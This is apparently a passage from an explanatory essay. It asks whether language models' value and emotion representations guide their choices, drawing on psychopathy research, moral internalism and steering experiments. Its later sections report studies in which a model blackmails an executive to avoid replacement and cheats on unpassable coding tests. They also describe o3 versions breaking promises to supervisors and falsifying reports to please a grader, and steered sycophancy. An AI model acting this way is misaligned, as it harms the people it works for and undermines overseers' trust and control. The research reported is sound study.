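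The fitted weights don't show which values an agent holds either. The careful driver's weight on harm is 2 and the cruel driver's is −2, but these signs only show how each agent stores harm relative to the voxel's response. What an agent does with a stored number depends on its rule for choosing. Harding makes the related point that a single activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it.

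By this argument, a brain score is no evidence about whether an agent is careful or seeks harm. Both agents are equally likely to produce the score, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the score doesn't change the probability that an agent is careful. The argument doesn't make it likely that any real language model seeks harm.

### When values change what an agent notices

The argument is limited because it assumes that both drivers encode harm equally well. An agent that was indifferent to harm might not encode it at all. If speed were its only feature, the correlation between the fitted predictions and the four responses would be 0.35, compared with 0.99 for the careful and cruel drivers. An agent might also encode harm weakly. If its harm numbers were a tenth of the size, ridge regression with the same λ would reduce the effect of each unit of harm on the prediction from 2 to about 0.11.

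A brain score could therefore help distinguish an agent that attends to harm from one that ignores it. It might even distinguish the careful driver from the cruel one, if their aims led them to notice different things. The careful driver might watch for children near the kerb, while the cruel driver watched for police. A brain region whose activity tracked the readers' concern for the children would then match the careful driver better.

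The agent that notices what the readers noticed scores higher, whatever its reasons. A kidnapper, for example, might attend to the children more closely than any of the readers did. Researchers therefore can't draw a conclusion about values from the difference in scores unless they know how values shape attention in both agents.

### People who seem to know but not care

The best-known evidence on whether people actually can know a value without holding it concerns psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves manipulation of other people, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. Clinicians usually assess it with the PCL-R, a checklist they score from interviews and official records.

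*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 men from the general population. Each man answered 21 of Greene's moral dilemmas. Seven were impersonal, like diverting the train, and 14 were personal, like pushing the man off the bridge.

All three groups endorsed impersonal harm more often than personal harm. The groups did not differ significantly in their overall answers (p = 0.81) or in the gap between the two kinds of dilemma (p = 0.80). They also scored similarly on a questionnaire about everyday matters, such as the importance of keeping promises and not stealing. But in a separate stress test, the psychopathic offenders were the only group without a significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol. Cima and colleagues conclude that these men understand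 right and wrong but do not care about it.

A sample of 14 psychopathic offenders and 35 controls is too small to show that the two groups are the same. If about half of each group says yes to a dilemma, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 31 percentage points. The psychopathic offenders were more willing to accept the harm in 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where it would help others, and in four of these the gap was between 20 and 40 points. Such gaps could be due to chance or to a real difference.

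The paper also reports that the psychopathic group had an average checklist score of 27.08, with a standard deviation of 8.61, and that everyone in the group scored at least 26. The scale ends at 40, so scores with that minimum and average can't vary this much, and at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.

Another problem is that each dilemma in the Dutch study ended with "Would you X?", a question about an imagined choice, while the study's title is about knowledge of right and wrong. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both what they would do and whether it would be acceptable. Psychopathic traits predicted what the students said they would do, but not what they considered acceptable. This is more direct evidence of a gap between judging and choosing than the Dutch study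 provides, although the students only imagined their choices and most were presumably far from psychopathic.

Larger samples suggest that moral judgement is slightly different in psychopathy, but not absent. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 people. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, so it accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the first and 1% in the second. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the evidence offers at best modest support for the idea that psychopathic people fail to understand moral principles.

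Differences between the components of psychopathy may also cancel out in a total score. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of offenders, found no meaningful link between the total score and moral decisions, but individual components predicted opposite decisions.

### Sorting wrongs from broken conventions

Researchers also test moral understanding by asking people to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. Earlier studies reported that psychopathic offenders treat the two alike, but the offenders may have called everything seriously wrong to make a good impression.

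Aharoni and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They asked 109 imprisoned offenders to sort acts into the two categories and told them how many belonged in each, so the offenders could not call everything a moral wrong. Total psychopathy score did not predict how well the offenders did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

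Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, doubts that the sorting task measured moral understanding. Telling people that exactly half the acts belong in each category makes the sorting easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, and Levy suggests that intelligent people can learn the pattern in how others use moral words. Offenders with higher scores on the emotional component of psychopathy did worse, which is consistent with their relying on this kind of learning and sometimes getting it wrong.

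Levy's explanation applies well to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text in which people use words like "wrong". A model could tell moral violations from conventional ones because it has learned how people use these words, whether or not the distinction affects what it does.

Other studies suggest that psychopathy affects more than motivation. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and may miss problems in judging other people's distress. When the study separated emotional distress from physical harm, it found that psychopathy did affect people's judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes a study that asked some people what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggest that people with psychopathy differ both in their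 own standards and in how they understand society's. The popular picture of psychopathy as perfect moral knowledge without concern for others is probably too simple.

Brain evidence also bears on the limit of the sign-flip argument. Cima and colleagues cite a study in which psychopathic people made much the same moral judgements as others but showed less amygdala activity. If that result is reliable, people who care less about a wrong may process it differently even when they agree that it is wrong, so their brains would not be simple sign-flipped copies of other people's.

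### The patient who reasoned well and chose badly

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, can also separate judgement from behaviour. The best-known patient, E.V.R., was a financial manager at a building firm until surgeons removed a tumour from this area. He still performed normally on cognitive tests, but he lost his social tact and went bankrupt, and his wife and friends left him. According to *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, researchers coined the term "acquired sociopathy" for this change.

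In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether E.V.R. had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, and he did about as well as healthy people. In his own life, though, he kept making decisions that went against his interests and failed to learn from the results.

E.V.R. is a clearer example of good reasoning alongside bad choices than of moral indifference. Many of his decisions harmed him, and he may still have cared about what he failed to protect. A person can value his marriage but be unable to make sensible decisions based on that value. Psychopathic offenders, by contrast, may never have developed such concern.

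E.V.R. was also only one patient, and later studies found problems with social understanding in others with ventromedial damage. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage higher up and further to the side, and 23 healthy people. Only the ventromedial group was worse than the healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. A review of lesion studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, reports that patients with ventromedial damage come up with fewer effective solutions to real-world problems, especially social ones. E.V.R. may have been unusual, or the spoken tests may have missed difficulties that appear when a person has to read someone's face and respond at once.

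It is unclear whether these patients' difficulties are mainly motivational. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* that apparent deficits in empathy could reflect a lack of either motivation or ability to empathise.

### Must a moral judgement motivate?

Suppose a colleague agrees that she ought to return the money she borrowed from you and has the money to do it, but feels no inclination to. Many people would doubt that she meant what she said, and motivational internalists would agree with them. In its strong form, internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be motivated to do it, at least a little. Externalists think a person can sincerely make that judgment without being motivated at all.

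According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation*, strong internalists hold that the motivation that comes with a moral judgment is still present when something like self-interest overrides it. A counterexample to their view would therefore have to be someone who sincerely makes a moral judgment but has no motivation at all to act on it, not just someone who acts selfishly.

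Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argues that patients like E.V.R. make moral judgments without being motivated to act on them. In her view, internalism, the claim that moral judgments intrinsically motivate, is either too weak to be philosophically interesting or strong enough for these patients to refute it.

Internalists have several replies. Michael Cholbi denies that the patients have moral beliefs. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that Cholbi can't explain their behaviour without attributing such beliefs to them. Yang Song objects that nothing guarantees the patients' judgements were sincere. Song adds that skin conductance, a measure of sweating that researchers have used as a sign of motivation, may not measure motivation. The patients' judgements also aren't entirely typical. Cima and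 colleagues cite evidence that, in personal dilemmas, the patients are more likely than healthy people to accept harming one person to help others.

These replies make it hard to refute internalism by pointing to a patient or a psychopathic offender. If the person is unmoved, an internalist can always say the judgement wasn't sincere. That also makes it harder to use internalism to learn anything about a language model.

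A system could predict which acts people will condemn and do nothing else with this information. According to internalism, anyone who sincerely judges theft to be wrong has some motivation not to steal. So if internalism is true, we can't conclude that the system judges theft to be wrong just because it represents wrongness. We would also need evidence that it is motivated not to steal. On this view, the system only represents what others would say. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this an "inverted commas" use of moral words, in which "wrong" means roughly "what people call wrong".

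Smith defends a weaker kind of internalism, which holds that someone who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it unless she is irrational. On this view, a system with no motivation could be making moral judgements and be irrational, or it could be making no moral judgements at all, and its brain score would be the same in both cases.

Externalism allows a third possibility, in which the system is fully rational and believes that theft is wrong but is indifferent to theft. But even an externalist should distinguish believing that theft is wrong from predicting that other people will disapprove of it. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community forbids without believing it is wrong to eat them. Similarly, a system that models readers' disapproval of theft may not itself believe that theft is wrong.

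Some theories of concepts raise a similar doubt about understanding. They hold that what someone means by a word depends partly on the role it plays in her thought and action. Fully grasping "wrong" would then include treating an act's wrongness as a reason not to do it. A system that only predicts condemnation would have a partial grasp, like someone who has never tasted wine but has read enough reviews to predict which bottles critics will call delicious. On a theory that ties a concept only to the things it picks out, the same system could fully understand "wrong" and still have no motivation to avoid wrong acts.

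Even if strong internalism is true, a moral judgment guarantees only some motivation, and holding a value requires more. Suppose a thief feels a twinge of reluctance before every burglary but goes through with it whenever there is something worth taking. He has the motivation that internalists require, but he doesn't hold a value against stealing.

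## Do a model's emotion and value representations guide its choices?

Researchers can test whether a language model acts on what it represents by changing its internal activity and seeing whether its choices change. A brain score can't show this. When recent experiments changed representations of emotions and moral concerns, models' answers changed. Changing representations of emotions also changed what a model did in simulated tasks. These results don't mean that the models hold stable values, because a model can learn what several parties want and act mainly on the wishes of whichever party its training has favoured.

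### What steering adds to a correlation

The usual intervention is steering, which researchers also used in the false-belief experiments. They often find a direction by subtracting the model's average activity on one kind of text from its average on another, and then add it while the model works on something else:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer for one word, v is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and α is the size of the push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Internal states are much larger in some models than in others, so researchers often give the strength of the push as a fraction of the typical length of h. A strength of 0.05 means the push is one twentieth of that length.

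Steering can distinguish the careful driver from the cruel one, although their brain scores are identical. We can find each driver's direction for harm by subtracting its average embedding of the two less harmful options from that of the two more harmful ones. If we then move the bus lane's embedding seven units along that direction, the bus lane registers as more harmful than driving through the crowd. The careful driver switches from taking the bus lane to waiting in traffic, while the cruel driver switches from driving through the crowd to taking the bus lane.

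Strong steering might disrupt a model whatever the direction, so experiments need controls. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered three models along emotion directions while the models interpreted photographs of faces. In one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, steering changed the emotion the model identified in 47% of photographs on average, but changed the gender it identified in only 2%. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect on the emotion. The effect of steering was therefore fairly specific, although interpreting a face is not a choice in the sense that matters for values.

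### Emotion directions and preferences in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied the choices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "afraid" and "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories about a character who felt that emotion, with 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. The stories could not use the word or its direct synonyms, so they had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

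The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each story, leaving out the opening, where the emotion might not yet be clear. They then calculated

v_e = m_e − m,

where m_e is the average for all stories about emotion e and m is the average across all the emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated properties of the text, they also removed the main patterns of activity that appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues.

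The resulting directions follow meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Activity along the "terrified" direction was higher when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although only one digit differed. The two main ways in which the 171 directions varied also resembled valence and arousal, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.66 with human ratings. (Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and suspect that simple embeddings of the emotion words might show a similar structure.)

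To measure Sonnet 4.5's preferences, the researchers wrote a list of 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone was rated 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

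They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity, and measured its activations on the words describing the activity. Across the 64 activities, activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with the Elo rating at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" direction correlated with it at −0.74. These correlations could have arisen even if neither direction influenced the choices, for example if the model refuses harmful requests for some other reason and harmful requests also tend to be hostile.

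The researchers therefore steered the model on the descriptions of half the activities, left the other half alone, and repeated all the comparisons. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated D points above another is preferred with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

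If the model chose an activity half the time over an equally rated one, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the activity's rating rose by 212 points, and about 15% of the time after the rating fell by 303. Across the 35 emotions tested, an emotion's original correlation with the ratings predicted how far steering would move them (correlation of 0.85).

This is good evidence that the directions affect the model's stated preferences, but the steering was strong, at half the typical length of the internal state. It was also applied to the words describing the activity, so it may have changed how the model represented the activity, for example by making help with a spreadsheet register as hostile. In that case, as in the bus lane experiment, the rule for choosing stays the same, and steering reveals that the rule favours pleasant options over hostile ones. The model also only had to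 name an option, not carry it out.

### Desperation, calm and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in simulated tasks where it had to act. In one, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Without steering, Alex blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. With a strength of only 0.05, the rates were:

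| Direction | Pushed towards it | Pushed away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

The researchers got similar results with programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only for the test cases. As the researchers moved the steering from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example where the model cheated while steered towards "desperate", its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation.

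Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so these effects don't depend only on whether an emotion is positive or negative. Strong steering towards "angry" also reduced blackmail, but only because Alex told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage.

Calm and desperation are not moral concepts, but their representations affected whether the model did something most people would condemn. In one run with calm suppressed, the model wrote "I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL" before acting, so it could name the act correctly without the word's moral associations stopping it.

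The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, which the researchers used because the released version recognised the scenario as a test too readily to blackmail anyone. Steering is also artificial. Without steering, activity along the "desperate" direction tended to be higher in versions of the story that produced more blackmail. This is some evidence of a similar effect, but the researchers compared only six versions of the story.

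### The same directions serve every character

In a chat, a language model writes the lines of a character, usually called the Assistant. Emotion directions such as "desperate" become active for the Assistant's emotions and also for those of the user and of characters in fiction. When Sofroniew and colleagues derived new directions from dialogues, they found one set for the emotions of whoever was speaking and another, nearly unrelated set for those of the other speaker. They got much the same directions when they replaced the human and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found none reserved for the Assistant, though they can't rule out that some exist.

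The directions also follow the emotion that is relevant at the moment, not a lasting mood. In eight test conversations, the emotions active at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those active just before the reply. The emotions active just before the reply predicted its emotional tone well (0.87).

The researchers then looked for a more persistent state. They trained a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. Its accuracy was between 39% and 83% on dialogues like those it was trained on, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, it responded weakly, and the passages it responded to had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A persistent state might still exist in a form that these methods don't detect, or the model might retrieve earlier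 emotions from the conversation when needed.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" to mean that representations of emotion concepts shape the model's behaviour in ways that resemble the effects of human emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

Even without a persistent state, the model could still have stable preferences. Its dispositions could lie in its weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, much as a person can be honest without thinking about honesty all day. But the lack of a persistent state means that a high reading on an emotion direction, or a good match between that direction and human brain activity, may concern a character in the text and not the Assistant.

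### Steering moral concerns

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that correspond more closely to values. They studied seven pairs of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each pair had a base model, trained mainly to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions.

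The researchers used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of the five moral foundations, such as care and authority. A typical care scenario describes a teenager laughing loudly as someone fumbles with their groceries. About 200 more scenarios described breaches of social convention, to control for rule-breaking in general. For each foundation, the researchers subtracted the model's average state at the end of the control scenarios from its average state at the end of that foundation's scenarios.

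To see whether the directions matched human judgements, Yu and colleagues applied them to Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In all seven base models, posts about a foundation scored higher on its direction than the comparison texts did, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.71 means that a random post about the foundation would outscore a random comparison text about 69% of the time. The match is modest, and the figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best layer for each case. The scores reflect which moral issue a post raises, not whether the model shares the writer's view of it.

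Steering models along these directions changed their answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns. The direction for care comes from descriptions of cruelty, but steering a model along it raised the model's score for care. Steering therefore seems to make the concern more prominent rather than make cruelty more attractive.

Yu and colleagues report the expected response in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because for each combination they tried every layer and chose the one with the strongest effect in the expected direction, among those where the answers changed roughly in proportion to the push. Small pushes often have roughly proportional effects whatever their direction, so with dozens of layers to choose from, even an unrelated direction might often pass. The result would be more informative with a matching count for random directions.

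The questionnaire results also carried over only partly to other measures. The researchers pushed models from authority towards care and gave them a second questionnaire, about general values such as tradition and benevolence. The models' answers shifted as theory predicts in 64 of 84 cases. Answers to a question about political views shifted as predicted in only 4 of 14 models. None of these tests required a model to give anything up for the value it endorsed.

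### Knowing what two parties want

Even a model that gives something up to behave well may do so for a reason other than valuing good behaviour. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for high scores will behave identically to one that aims to do what the developers intend.

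In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims by changing what a model believed. They used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in one training run without safety training. They further trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. These described what the grader rewarded and also what OpenAI's leadership wanted, what users of AI coding tools wanted or, as a control, what European Union law required.

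Most of the documents concerned trivial matters of programming style. In one copy, the grader favours double quotation marks and the leadership favours single ones, and in the other copy the preferences are reversed. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers define

grader gap = r₁ − r₂,

where r₁ is how often the first copy uses double marks and r₂ is how often the second copy does. If both copies follow the grader, the gap is positive. If both follow the leadership, it is negative, and if the documents make no difference, it is zero. The documents set a second party against the grader because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that everyone wants double marks.

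Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap grew from the early to the late versions of o3 when the grader was one of the two parties in conflict. It changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership. A growing tendency to act on whatever was in the documents therefore does not fully explain the change.

The researchers then replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it couldn't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

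| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The copy of the late version that had learned that the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, even though this meant failing the task. Comparison with the other copy shows that this behaviour depended heavily on the grader, although the first copy would appear to value honesty if seen on its own. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

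In one example, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any lie as a serious failure, considered what the grader would accept, and then broke its promise. It clearly had information about both parties' wishes and acted on the grader's. It may not have recalled both every time, since in another example it mentioned only the grader's preference, and the researchers found that models didn't always bring up what the documents had taught them. The researchers considered several other explanations for the growing gap, including better learning from the documents and longer reasoning, and found none sufficient.

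To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but on three of four sets of tasks the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, so they don't show how the released o3 or later models behave.

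### Is it enough to connect values to action?

These experiments bear on a hopeful argument about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. If a model already represents human values, developers may only need to connect those representations to its behavior, rather than teach it the values from scratch.

Part of this argument has good support. Yu and colleagues found directions for all five foundations in models before instruction training. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the base version of Sonnet 4.5 already had much the same preferences among the 64 activities as the finished version. The main exceptions were that the finished version had a consistently weaker preference for misaligned and unsafe activities.

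Training rewards behaviour, and different representations can produce the same behaviour. A model could keep its promises because it represents promise-breaking as wrong, or because it represents the grader as checking. Both would earn full marks, and the difference would show only if the grader made a mistake or the model believed that no one was checking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that alignment training on a model that seeks reward may teach it to satisfy the grader without changing its values.

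Developers could try to avoid this by adjusting the representations directly, but a direction with an attractive name is not necessarily a good guide to action. When Sofroniew and colleagues pushed Sonnet 4.5 towards "loving", it became more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally responded with a polite explanation of coincidence and selective memory. With the push, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the belief. Pushing the other way made its replies harsher. A caring adviser has to judge when honesty should come before affection, and strengthening the "loving" direction doesn't provide that judgement. The five moral foundations raise the same problem, because directions for care and authority don't determine what to do when an order is cruel.

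It is also unclear whether making a model more like the brain would help. Karpov and colleagues tried to improve moral accuracy with brain data and found no reliable benefit.

Connections that work at one stage of training may also change at the next. With the strongest steering Yu and colleagues used, instruction training increased the typical shift in questionnaire answers from about 0.08 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Llama-3.1-8B, and from about 0.03 to 0.52 in Mistral-7B. In all four Qwen pairs, however, the shift was two to four times smaller in the instruction-trained model than in the base model. Some of these differences may reflect how well base models answer questionnaires. Still, the same kind of direction can gain or lose influence depending on how developers continue the training, and the o3 results show a model becoming more responsive to its grader within a single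 training run.

Researchers could test the hopeful argument by following one model through training. At each stage, they could find a direction for honesty, steer along it, and measure whether the model became more or less likely to keep a promise that put it at a disadvantage. They could repeat the test with copies that held opposite beliefs about the grader, and in situations that raised activity along the "desperate" direction. If the model learned to keep its promises whatever it believed about the grader, and steering against honesty still made it break them, that would be evidence that training had connected the right representation to action.
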